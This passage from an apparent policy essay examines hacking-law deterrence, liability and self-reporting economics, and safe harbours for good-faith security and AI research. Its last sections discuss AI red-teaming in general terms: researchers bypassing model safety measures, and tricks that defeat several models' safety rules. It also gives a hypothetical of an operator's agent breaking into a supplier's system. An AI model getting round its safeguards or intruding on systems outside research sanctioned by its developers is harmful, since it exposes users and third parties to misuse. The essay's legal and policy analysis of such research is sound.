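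After a police takedown around Christmas, attacks fell by 20% to 40%, then recovered within about six weeks. The takedown may not have caused the whole fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four attack counts had also dropped significantly the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains. They belonged to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains to the FBI in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

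| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Suspended sentence over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Webstresser seizure and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
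| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | Vu and colleagues |

The takedowns had more effect on sellers than on buyers. Of the 48 booters that police took down in December 2022, 23 never returned, and one developer was soon advertising for freelance work. The booters that reopened got 80% to 90% less traffic than before. But the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found new booters or other methods.

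Many customers don't seem to have been very frightened. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a simple way to hide an IP address. One customer's software kept ordering attacks from a seized booter for months, apparently because nobody had noticed the seizure.

Police also set up fake booters, which let people register and then told them that what they were trying to buy was illegal. These sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that the fake sites were mainly useful for making customers wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police. This is plausible, although attacks recovered while the fake sites were in use.

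### Warnings on decoy computers

Some experiments come closer to ordinary hacking. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers at a university and waited for intruders to guess the passwords. Some computers, chosen at random, then displayed a warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties and that the system was recording everything. One experiment used 86 computers and another used 502. Intruders who got the warning were no more likely to leave at once and came back just as often, but their visits were shorter.

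The team then tried a shorter message, which said only that the system was under surveillance. START's research summary *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) reports that 660 computers received an average of 4.48 intrusions with the banner and 4.44 without it. The banner seemed to affect hesitant intruders, who had typed no commands on their first visit. On their second visit, 38% of them typed some if they had seen the banner, compared with 47% if they had not. The banner made no such difference among intruders who had typed commands the first time.

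Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, similarly found that the long warning reduced activity by intruders using ordinary accounts but not by those with administrator privileges. The latter accounted for three-quarters of the intrusions.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, reviewed all three studies and rated the banners "Ineffective". That rating is fair if the aim is to keep intruders out. The effects on hesitant or less powerful intruders might be real, but researchers who test enough subgroups will usually find one in which a treatment seems to work.

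The experiments were a weak test of the law. A decoy in the 2017 study accepted a password only after 150 to 200 attempts, so many of the intruders were probably using password-guessing software, which a warning cannot deter. The people who did read a warning saw it only after they had broken in.

### Being caught and being punished

Criminologists usually find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Collier and colleagues cite a long history of research finding that harsh sentences had little deterrent effect. They also cite a study by Isak Ladegaard in which sales on online drug markets seemed to rise after widely reported sentences.

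Collier and colleagues found that court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. The longest prison term they describe went to a British teenager who had run a booter named Titaniumstresser. He received 24 months in April 2017, which an appeal court later cut to 21, and no significant fall in attacks followed. Attacks did fall for three weeks after another teenager received a suspended sentence over vDOS, though one pair of cases proves little.

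Doubling the sentence raises the expected punishment as much as doubling the chance of conviction. But the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that people fear a mild punishment they are sure to receive more than a terrible one they hope to escape. One likely reason is that people who are caught suffer losses before any sentence. Police may take a suspect's computers, and Daniel Cuthbert lost his job when he was arrested. Those losses also come soon, while the fifth year of a prison term is years away.

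Potential attackers also know little about the sentences they face. Hui and colleagues reproduce posts from a hacker forum, mostly written between 2008 and 2011. One user guessed that police would come for 10% to 20% of American hackers and 40% to 50% of Europeans, and believed that China executed people for hacking. Another wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." A third recommended connecting through a country that did not cooperate with the hacker's own. Hui and colleagues chose these posts to illustrate their argument, so the posts do not show how common each view was.

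The advice about uncooperative countries agrees with their statistics. Attacks did not decline on countries that refused to preserve data for foreign police. Such countries could still have severe hacking laws, but attackers abroad had less reason to fear being traced. The countries that made reservations may have differed in other ways too, but none of these studies comes closer to separating the effects of the risk of being caught and of the punishment.

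### Can an example teach a norm?

A prosecutor might reply that convictions work slowly, by teaching students and hobbyists what the rules are. There is some evidence that young people need this teaching, since many booter customers wrongly believed that buying an attack was legal.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people in the UK who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States. Both had been rising, but during the campaign the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to almost zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the last advert. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

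Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a belief, common among booter customers, that attacks were nearly harmless and effectively legal. They doubt that the adverts made people recalculate their risks. Their explanation supports having the offence, since the adverts would have been false without it, but the campaign did not need a new conviction to work.

Attitudes did change over the longer term. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023, more HackForums users feared arrest and fewer claimed that booters were legal than five years earlier, when users had mostly talked about how little British police could do. In those years the police arrested people, seized sites, ran fake ones and posted warnings on the forum, so nobody can say how much any conviction contributed.

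Police have also warned young people in person. In August 2015 British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from the booter LizardStresser, and visited about 50 others who had registered there, although registering was not an offence. In December 2016 police in 13 countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101. After the Webstresser seizure, Europol, the EU's police agency, said that 250 British customers would receive visits or warnings and that police would also target Dutch customers.

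Collier and colleagues describe these visits but do not estimate their effect, and could not have done so with their data. The December 2016 operation fell within the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, when attacks were already low. The effect of fifty visits would also be hard to detect among tens of thousands of attacks a week. A better study would follow the people police visited and compare them with similar customers police did not visit.

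There is still a reasonable case for the visits. Many booter operators started out as customers, so a warning at 15 might keep someone from running an illegal business at 19. A visit also doesn't give the young person a criminal record, so an ineffective visit does much less harm than an ineffective prosecution.

### People who mean no harm

None of these studies followed people with harmless intent. Someone who pays to knock a rival offline intends the disruption, even if he considers it a prank. The intruders on the decoy computers are harder to classify. Maimon and colleagues note that some intruders only want to explore, but they had no way to ask these intruders why they broke in. If the hesitant intruders were mostly curious, the banner worked best on the people least likely to do damage.

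A conviction like Cuthbert's would prevent harm only if curious testers did appreciable harm and others became more careful after hearing of the conviction. Some testers do cause harm, as Robert Morris did, but falling sales of monthly attack subscriptions cannot show how many do, or whether Morris's conviction made later students more careful.

People with harmless intent may well be easier to deter than booter customers. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2017 survey had changed or dropped a project for fear of legal action, while attacks recovered within about six weeks of the December 2022 takedown. The two figures measure different things, but they give some reason to worry that a well-publicised prosecution discourages researchers for longer than it discourages attackers.

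## How penalties change care, experiment and self-reporting

The comparison between a thief's expected loss and a researcher's rests on an economic theory that treats a penalty as a price. The theory also predicts how penalties change the care people take and the experiments they try, and it can be used to calculate how large the penalty should be for people who report their own violations.

### The expected penalty

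In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published 1968), Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time on something else. The expected penalty is p × S, where p is the chance that he is caught and punished and S is the sanction expressed in money, including lost work and the misery of prison. A one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 sanction gives an expected penalty of $10,000.

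A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 million sanction has the same expected penalty as a certain $10,000 fine. Police and courts cost money, while fines cost almost nothing to collect, so if offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and punish them very severely. Becker did not recommend this in general. Judges widely believed that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment, and the booter studies also suggest this. In his model, this means that offenders like risk and prefer a small chance of a huge penalty to a larger chance of a moderate one.

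Rare but severe punishment is especially unsuitable for people with harmless intent, because someone who reports her own intrusion could have to pay the full $1 million.

### Care and the amount of activity

Private lawsuits raise a further question, which is whether a person should pay for all the harm he causes or only for harm he causes carelessly. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated two decisions, how carefully to do something and how often. If a driver takes care x and drives y miles, society's net gain is

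a(x, y) − y × l(x),

where a is the driver's own benefit, after the trouble of taking care, and l is the expected harm to pedestrians per mile. Under strict liability the driver pays for all the harm, so his own net gain is the same as society's, and he chooses the best level of care and the best number of miles. Under negligence he pays nothing as long as he is careful enough. He therefore takes care but ignores the remaining harm when deciding how far to drive, and may go out on a whim even though each extra mile endangers someone.

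Suppose a company tests AI agents on the open internet, where each test could harm other people's systems. Precautions cost $100 an hour, and courts expect 20 hours of them per test. These figures are invented.

| Precautions per test | Expected harm to others | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, negligence with a clear standard | Company's cost, negligence with a vague standard |
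|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours ($1,000) | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 |
| 20 hours ($2,000) | $3,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| 30 hours ($3,000) | $2,200 | $5,200 | $3,000 | $3,220 |

Under strict liability and under negligence with a clear standard, the company's cheapest choice is 20 hours, which is also best for society. But at 20 hours, a test costs the company $5,000 under strict liability and $2,000 under negligence. If a test is worth $4,000 to the company, the company will run it only under negligence, and society will lose $1,000. This is why Shavell preferred strict liability when only the injurer can prevent the harm.

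His calculation gives all the benefits of an activity to the person who does it or to customers who pay for it, but research often benefits people who pay nothing. If the company publishes its results and they are worth $1,500 to other developers, the test produces $5,500 of benefit for $5,000 of cost, and strict liability prevents it. A grant of $1,500 would make the test worthwhile for the company, but a court hearing a victim's claim cannot award one.

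Courts could in principle treat excessive testing as negligent. Shavell doubted that they could judge how much of an activity is too much, since they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. He added that people also neglect other things the standard of care leaves out, such as research into safety technology. Under negligence, a company may take every customary precaution with its agents but spend too little on inventing better precautions.

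According to Shavell (2018), strict liability can do little to reduce risk when an activity is already safe if done with due care. Testing an AI agent on an isolated network, where it can't reach anyone else's computer, would cost the company about the same under strict liability as under negligence. Shavell's later work mentions that strict liability has the advantage of not requiring the victim to prove carelessness. Under a negligence rule, drivers may text because they expect that nobody can prove it, and an operator who keeps poor records might reason the same way.

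Strict liability also gives careful people a reason to hide harm, because they expect to pay for it anyway. *Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence is the better rule if injurers can spend money on avoiding liability as well as on taking care. Under negligence, an operator who took proper precautions has much less reason to delete logs.

Victims can also prevent harm, for example by not leaving passwords in shared files. If they receive full compensation whatever they do, they have less reason to take precautions. Courts can refuse to compensate careless victims, but Shavell proved that no liability rule of this kind leads both sides to choose the right amount of care and activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. He concluded that strict liability suits cases in which it matters more to limit the injurer's activity than the victim's. He used this to explain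 why keepers of wild animals are strictly liable, since their activity is unusual and dangerous while their neighbours are only going about their lives. Running a website is an ordinary activity too. Running an AI agent was unusual until recently, but this argument for strict liability weakens as more people do it.

### When the standard is vague

In the last column of the table, nobody knows exactly how much care a court will demand. The company expects to lose in court 90% of the time if it spends 10 hours on precautions, 50% of the time if it spends 20, and 10% of the time if it spends 30. Its cheapest choice is now 30 hours, which costs $3,000 for precautions plus a tenth of the remaining $2,200 of harm. The last ten hours cost $1,000 and prevent only $800 of harm, but they also cut the chance that the company must pay for the remaining harm from 50% to 10%. Richard Craswell and John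 Calfee explained this effect in 1986.

Vagueness does not always make people over-cautious. If victims won 40% of the time regardless of what the company had done, its cheapest choice would be 10 hours of care, at $3,000, because further care would do little to protect it. Over-caution also depends on a negligent company having to pay for all the harm. If it owed only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, a company that fell slightly short would owe little and have less reason to do more than necessary.

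Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a little more uncertainty may raise or lower a company's effort only slightly. The harm to the company comes from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove of what it did. They think this is why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. In the table, the lowest cost of running a test rises from $2,000 to $3,220 when the standard becomes vague. The company would then drop a test worth $3,000 to it, even if other people would have gained enough from the results to justify the risk.

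Under hacking laws, the uncertainty is usually about whether an act was permitted, so a researcher cannot reduce the legal risk of a doubtful web request by sending it carefully.

### The price of owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model to offenders who can report themselves. Someone who reports pays a fixed price, r. Someone who keeps quiet pays S if caught and nothing otherwise. He will report if

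r ≤ p × S.

If the penalty is $100,000 and someone who stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for silence is $10,000, so the penalty for reporting must be no higher than that. A rule that charges reporters the full $100,000 encourages people to stay silent, because they expect to pay ten times as much if they report.

Charging people who report themselves $10,000 doesn't weaken deterrence, because someone considering the offence expects to pay $10,000 on average whether or not he plans to report it. The authorities save money because they need not look for people who come forward. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and collecting a payment costs $500. Each report saves, on average, a tenth of an investigation, or $2,000. But the authorities must also collect payments from the 90% of reporters they would never have caught, which costs an average of $450 per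 reporter. The net saving is $1,550 per reporter, and it is larger when the victim already knows about the intrusion and wants to know who did it, because one confession can end the search.

The penalty for someone who confesses should rise as evidence accumulates. If investigators have traced the intrusion to one office and the chance of catching the intruder has risen to 50%, he will pay up to $50,000 to settle. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommended a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one for someone who waits until they have a lot. They thought actual reductions were often too small to persuade people to report themselves.

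Self-reporting can also spare people prison. Suppose the $100,000 sanction consists of a $40,000 fine, which is all the money a man has, and a prison term that he dreads as much as losing another $60,000. If he reports himself, he can pay the $10,000 price in cash and avoid prison, although the threat of prison helps persuade him to report. If he dislikes risk, he will pay more than $10,000 to avoid the chance of the full sanction.

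Full immunity for reporters is harder to defend in this model. If reporting carried no penalty, someone who thought it worth $3,000 to look through a hospital's records could break in and then report himself. Kaplow and Shavell note that the same rule holds for accidents, with the penalty multiplied by the chance of an accident. If one experiment in twenty ends in an intrusion and the penalty after reporting is $10,000, the experimenter expects to pay $500 per experiment, which gives him a reason to take precautions. Full immunity would remove that reason.

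### Adding the value of an early warning

The only benefit of a report considered so far is a cheaper investigation. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds clean-up to the model. Companies that don't report clean up only if the authorities catch them, so reporting also makes clean-up more likely, a benefit that the original calculation left out.

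Suppose an intrusion does $25,000 of harm if nobody reports it, and a prompt report prevents $18,000 of that, because the owner can change the exposed passwords before a criminal uses them. An intrusion that someone reports then does $7,000 of harm. A higher price would deter people whose activity was worth more than the harm it did, and a lower one would permit activity worth less. Ignoring the cost of investigations, the best price for reporters is therefore $7,000, not $10,000. More generally, it is the smaller of

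p × S and h − B,

where h is the harm without a report and B is the harm that a report prevents. If the report prevented only $5,000 of harm, the remaining harm would be $20,000, but the price would have to stay at $10,000 because nobody would pay more.

If a report also warns other owners of the same flaw, B may be larger than h. The best price is then negative, meaning the reporter should receive a reward. Kaplow and Shavell saw that rewards might improve results in their model but set them aside because they did not match actual practice. Many software companies now pay them. The formula works only if h counts all the harm, including the owner's cost of checking what the intruder did. Otherwise it will reward people for causing trouble and then reporting it.

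The case for a low price for self-reporting is stronger if some people are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the people who might cause an intrusion face a 10% chance of being caught and the other half a 2% chance. People in the second group expect to pay only $2,000 if they stay silent, so they won't report at a price of $7,000. They will report if the price is cut to $2,000, and each new report prevents $18,000 of harm. The cut also encourages some additional intrusions by people in the first group, but each of these costs society at most $5,000, which is the $7,000 of harm minus the intruder's benefit of at least $2,000. The lower price is better unless it causes more than 3.6 additional intrusions for every new report.

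### Who finds the flaws first

A legal threat can also change who examines a system. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models a choice that hackers make before they have found anything. The model draws on the interviews about legal risk that co-author Sunoo Park conducted with researchers.

The model has good hackers, who report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and bad ones, who exploit or sell it. Each hacker chooses one system to examine. An open system costs nothing to examine. A closed one costs k, which can include both the work of understanding an undocumented product and the risk of a lawsuit. If n hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds a flaw first is

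w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)],

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a weight that increases with skill. If three hackers have weights of 3, 1 and 1, the best of them has a 60% chance and each of the others has 20%.

Fewer people look at a closed system, so a hacker has a better chance of being the first to find a flaw there. A hacker will choose it over an open system if the value of the flaw, multiplied by the improvement in the chance of being first, is greater than the extra cost of examining the closed system. Suppose that cost is $10,000, and a flaw is worth $100,000 to a bad hacker and $20,000 to a good one. The bad hacker will choose the closed system if it improves the chance of being first by more than 10 percentage points, but the good one needs an improvement of more than 50 points. If the improvement is 30 points, the bad hacker examines the closed system and the good one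 stays with the open one. Raising the cost of examining a system therefore drives away well-meaning testers first.

Park and Park proved this for two hackers and two systems, and then for many systems of different values, an uncertain number of hackers, and rewards that vary from person to person. Their main theorem is that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to find it first. They tried 54 combinations of assumptions in which a fifth of the hackers were bad. An average of 63 hackers or fewer was enough in 46 of them, but in the most demanding case, where good and bad hackers had almost the same rewards, the figure was 4,303. All of these figures are cautious upper estimates.

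The theorem depends on bad hackers generally gaining more from a flaw than good ones do, which is plausible given the offers some interviewed researchers described. It also assumes that closed systems are possible to break into and worth the trouble. With few hackers or a very high k, perhaps nobody will examine an obscure product, so secrecy does protect it. At least some good hackers must also be able to examine open systems at no cost, for example by finding a flaw by accident. If everyone faced even a small cost, the proof might fail for very large numbers of hackers, although Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers.

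They also assume that examining a closed system burdens good and bad hackers equally. This probably understates the effect of legal risk, which falls more heavily on researchers than on thieves. On the other hand, the model ends when someone finds the flaw. If the owner takes a year to repair it, users benefit much less from a good hacker finding it first. Park and Park acknowledge that developers are struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI tools now find.

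The theorem compares open and closed systems that exist side by side, whereas a hacking law makes almost every system riskier to examine. Such a law would still tend to discourage the people with the least to gain, who in this model are mostly good hackers. But it might also reduce the total number of attackers, and the theorem does not show which effect is larger. The theorem is a much better guide for an individual owner deciding whether to threaten researchers. A company that threatens them while its competitors welcome them should expect thieves to make up a larger share of the people examining its product.

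### Misjudged odds, empty pockets and victims

People act on their own estimate of p. An operator who thinks the chance of being caught is 1% will pay at most $1,000 to report, even if the true chance is 10%. The hackers' guesses in their forum posts varied widely. Kaplow and Shavell add that some people do not know they have done anything they ought to report. An operator whose agent broke into a supplier's system overnight cannot report it until he finds out, however little reporting costs.

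A financial penalty cannot take more than a person has. A student with $5,000 and a 10% chance of being caught expects to lose at most $500, so he will not pay $10,000 to report. The threat of a private lawsuit is also weaker against a poor defendant. Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident. The expected harm is $10,000, but the company expects to lose only $500, so strict liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on precautions.

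Victims need compensation whether or not the reporter's payment is the right amount for deterrence. If a prompt report reduces the harm to $7,000 and the reporter pays $7,000, the payment can cover the victim's whole loss. If the remaining harm is $20,000 and reporters will pay no more than $10,000, someone else has to pay the other $10,000, or the victim bears it. If the law made the reporter pay the full $20,000, he would keep quiet, and the victim would probably get nothing.

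The law can instead raise the penalty for staying silent. If S rose to $200,000, a person with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would pay up to $20,000 to report, enough to compensate the victim in full. Similarly, Kaplow and Shavell note that hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. But a heavier penalty has little effect on people who could not pay the old one, and it is unfair to an operator who did not know what his agent had done, unless the law punishes only those who knew.

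## Legal protection for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit. Reducing the penalty for people who confess, by contrast, still treats them as wrongdoers. Prosecutors, copyright officials, legislatures and companies all offer safe harbours to people who test systems in order to fix them. Each can give up only its own power to object, so a researcher may need several safe harbours at once.

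### The Justice Department's policy

Under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith research. The policy's definition of good faith works fairly well when applied to the older cases. Josh Renaud, who looked at a public web page and warned the state before publishing, would qualify easily. Randal Schwartz probably would not, because he told nobody what he had found, and neither would Robert Morris, who released a worm onto working computers. The test is whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm, so a careful tester whose request accidentally crashes a badly built server can still qualify.

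Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against it, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and may need that office's approval. This consultation may protect researchers as much as the definition does, because a prosecutor handling their first hacking case could easily mistake a security test for an attack.

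The Justice Department can withdraw the policy without a vote in Congress. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge, so someone who tests a system in 2026 could be charged in 2031, after the policy has changed, and could not hold the department to the earlier version.

The policy also does not bind anyone outside the federal government. Park and Albert point out that state and tribal governments can prosecute too, as Oregon did in Schwartz's case. Washington State is unusual in excluding "white hat security research" from its statutory definition of unauthorised access.

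Private lawsuits also remain possible. Pfefferkorn reviewed the decisions that followed *Van Buren* and found that lower courts had read "loss" narrowly only where their own precedents already did. Even those courts count the cost of repairing a flaw, so a company that spends $5,000 fixing one can sue the person who reported it. In the earlier invented example, the researcher expected to lose $2,000. If federal charges accounted for a tenth of that amount and lawsuits for the rest, a perfectly reliable charging policy would save her only $200.

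### The copyright exemption

The DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks covers software, because software is a copyrighted work. A researcher who decrypts the software in her own insulin pump may therefore break the law before she finds anything. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, exempts certain activities from the ban.

In 2015, security research first received a broad exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, covering consumer devices, voting machines, vehicles and some medical implants. The Librarian of Congress removed the device limits in 2018. Until 2021, a researcher lost the exemption if she broke any other law, so a dispute over the CFAA could also leave her without copyright protection. Breaking another law no longer ends the exemption, but the exemption gives no defence against that law.

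To qualify, the researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner of the computer. Her purpose and methods must meet the good-faith test in the Justice Department's policy, which borrowed its definition from the Copyright Office. She does not have to tell the manufacturer what she finds. The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not distributing tools for doing so, which can be a problem if she wants others to check her results.

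The current exemption runs until October 2027, and its supporters have to ask for renewal each time. A laboratory planning a five-year project on car software cannot be sure that its last years will be lawful.

### Promises from companies

Many companies run disclosure programmes, which take reports of flaws from outsiders, or bug bounties, which also pay for them. Unlike the Justice Department, a system's owner can remove the basis for a charge of unauthorised access, at least on its own computers, by giving permission in advance. In *Safe Harbour*, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 declares research under its policy authorised for the purposes of hacking law, waives conflicting terms of use and promises not to sue over accidental violations in good faith.

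Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy shows what companies ask in return for legal protection. Testers must attack only their own accounts and exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists. They must avoid reading stored messages, keep no data, and report any data they see by accident. They may not tell outsiders about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission.

Testers must also register with a special email address and add their username to every request they send to Anthropic's servers, which helps the company tell testers from thieves. A thief could copy a username, but it would lead investigators to a registered account.

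Anthropic promises not to sue anyone who "in our sole determination" has made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, recommends against clauses that let the organisation alone decide this. It thinks the organisation and the researcher should try to agree on whether the research was in good faith, and look to common practice if they cannot. It also wants protection to begin when the research does, rather than when the researcher submits a report, and opposes withdrawing it later. These terms are sensible because a company that has just learned of an embarrassing flaw is poorly placed to judge whether the person who found it acted in good faith.

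Anthropic also requires testers to comply with all applicable laws. Read strictly, this condition is circular, since whether the access is legal depends on whether Anthropic has permitted it. A court would probably not read it so strictly, but the DMCA exemption had a similar clause, and the Librarian of Congress removed it.

### The Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal and Britain

In most countries, good-faith researchers depend on the system owner's promise not to take legal action or the prosecutor's decision not to charge them. Belgium and Portugal protect such research by statute, so an accused researcher can rely on that protection in court.

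| Country | Form of protection | Main conditions | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Official guideline of 2013, revised in 2018, and a prosecutors' policy | Report to the owner promptly, take no more than necessary, follow the owner's disclosure policy | Prosecutors can still bring a case, and owners need not adopt a policy |
| Belgium | Statute in force since February 2023, replaced by similar provisions in 2024 | No intent to harm, no more intrusion than necessary, a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, no publication without official consent | Systems outside Belgium and any unnecessary act |
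| Portugal | Statute of December 2025 | Report immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, seek no profit beyond normal pay, delete data within ten days of the repair | Private claims, and methods such as phishing, password theft and flooding a system with traffic |
| Britain | Government commitment of late 2025 | None yet | All offences under the CMA |

Dutch prosecutors consider whether a hacker served an important public interest, whether he went further than necessary, and whether he could have used a less drastic method. In 2013 a Dutch court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for logging in to a medical laboratory's records with a password that a patient had passed on. It held that he had gone further than was necessary to expose the weakness. In 2020 Victor Gevers reported that he had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter said it had seen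 no evidence of this, but Dutch prosecutors believed him and decided not to charge him because he had behaved as an ethical hacker.

The Belgian and Portuguese statutes do not require the owner's consent, which matters because more than half of the companies that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked for permission never answered. In exchange, the Belgian statute gives the government control over publication. The Dutch guideline suggests about 60 days for fixing software and six months for hardware, after which publication is expected. In Belgium, if the flaw remains unfixed, the researcher can only ask the national cybersecurity centre for permission to publish. If the centre is slow or reluctant to embarrass a company, the owner is under much less pressure to make repairs.

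Portugal's ban on profit clearly excludes anyone who asks for money to keep quiet. It is less clear whether a freelance researcher's bounty counts as normal pay, which someone who lives on bounties would want to know before starting.

In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers. *Above the Parapets*, written in 2026, still described this as a commitment to revise the Computer Misuse Act and an opportunity for campaigners. Until Parliament passes a defence, British researchers depend on prosecutors not to charge them.

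There seems to be no published comparison of how many flaws researchers reported before and after any of these changes. Some programmes have figures only for the period afterwards. In 2020 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to accept reports of security flaws from the public and to promise not to pursue legal action against people who followed the rules. By the end of 2022 its shared reporting platform had received more than 1,300 valid reports, and agencies had fixed over four-fifths of the flaws. Nobody knows how many of these reports researchers would have made anyway.

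A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret now. In January 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties because worthless reports written with AI took up so much time. A better measure of a safe harbour's effect would be the number of confirmed flaws that owners repaired, compared with the number in a similar country that had not changed its law.

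### Testing AI models

Many tests of AI models involve no break-in. A researcher opens an ordinary account and types requests, for example to see whether the model will help write malware or whether it describes job applicants of different races differently. Contract matters more here than hacking law, and the company's terms of service can forbid the test itself. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have barred users from bypassing its safety measures, but a researcher has to try bypassing them to find out whether they work.

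The Justice Department has said that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself warrant federal charges. However, a developer can still close a researcher's account without legal action. In 2024 Midjourney closed the account of Reid Southen, an artist who was documenting the copyrighted characters that its image generator would reproduce, and then closed two more that he had opened to finish the work.

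That year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows accepted disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Companies already had programmes that gave researchers access, but these were small, and developers chose their own examiners.

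The technical safe harbour is harder to design because an automated filter can't distinguish a researcher who asks for instructions to make a nerve agent from a poisoner. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or could set up a transparent appeal process for people who had lost their accounts. Vouching lets a project start without fear of interruption, but it excludes independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. An appeal is open to everybody and lets the developer look at what the person did, though a doctoral student may lose months waiting for a decision. Offering both would be better than either alone. Neither requires the developer to let the model answer the dangerous request, only to let the researcher keep or regain access.

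Researchers also asked the Copyright Office to extend the DMCA exemption to research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported them. In October 2024 the Office recommended against the extension, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their own services, through terms of service and account bans, rather than from the rule against breaking digital locks. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

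This was a reasonable reading of the law, since an exemption from the DMCA would not have reopened any closed accounts. But it left researchers unsure whether talking a model out of its safety rules could count as breaking a digital lock. That seems unlikely in most cases, but few people would want to test the question in court.

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with agreed rules for researchers. It also called for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and for a shared system to pass reports on to everyone affected. A shared system matters because a trick that defeats one model's safety rules often works on others. Under its disclosure programme, Anthropic asks a researcher whose discovery affects several AI services to report separately to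 each. If ten developers were affected, the researcher could have to follow a different set of rules for each and risk an unfriendly reply every time.

### What companies now offer AI researchers

Companies have since taken up part of the 2024 proposal. An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report people for good-faith research on its AI systems, even if they bypass technical protections. It also waives conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If someone else sues the researcher, the organisation will say, if asked, that the work was in good faith.

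The definition extends the familiar one beyond security flaws to any "unintended outcome", which would include a biased answer. The information a study produces must mainly serve the safety of the AI system or the people who use it. The requirement doesn't explicitly cover people who are harmed by a system they never use, such as a job applicant whom an employer's model unfairly rejects. A study on her behalf qualifies only if making the model fairer counts as making it safer. It probably does, but the wording could be clearer.

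The safe harbour applies only to research reported to the organisation while its programme is active. It does not mention account closures. A company that has waived its terms has no good reason to close an account for breaking them, but an automated system may do it anyway, and the statement provides no way to appeal.

Adoption is also voluntary. According to HackerOne, new programmes include its safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but organisations must opt in to the one for AI. An organisation that opts in needs HackerOne's help to switch it off, which makes a hasty withdrawal after bad publicity less likely.

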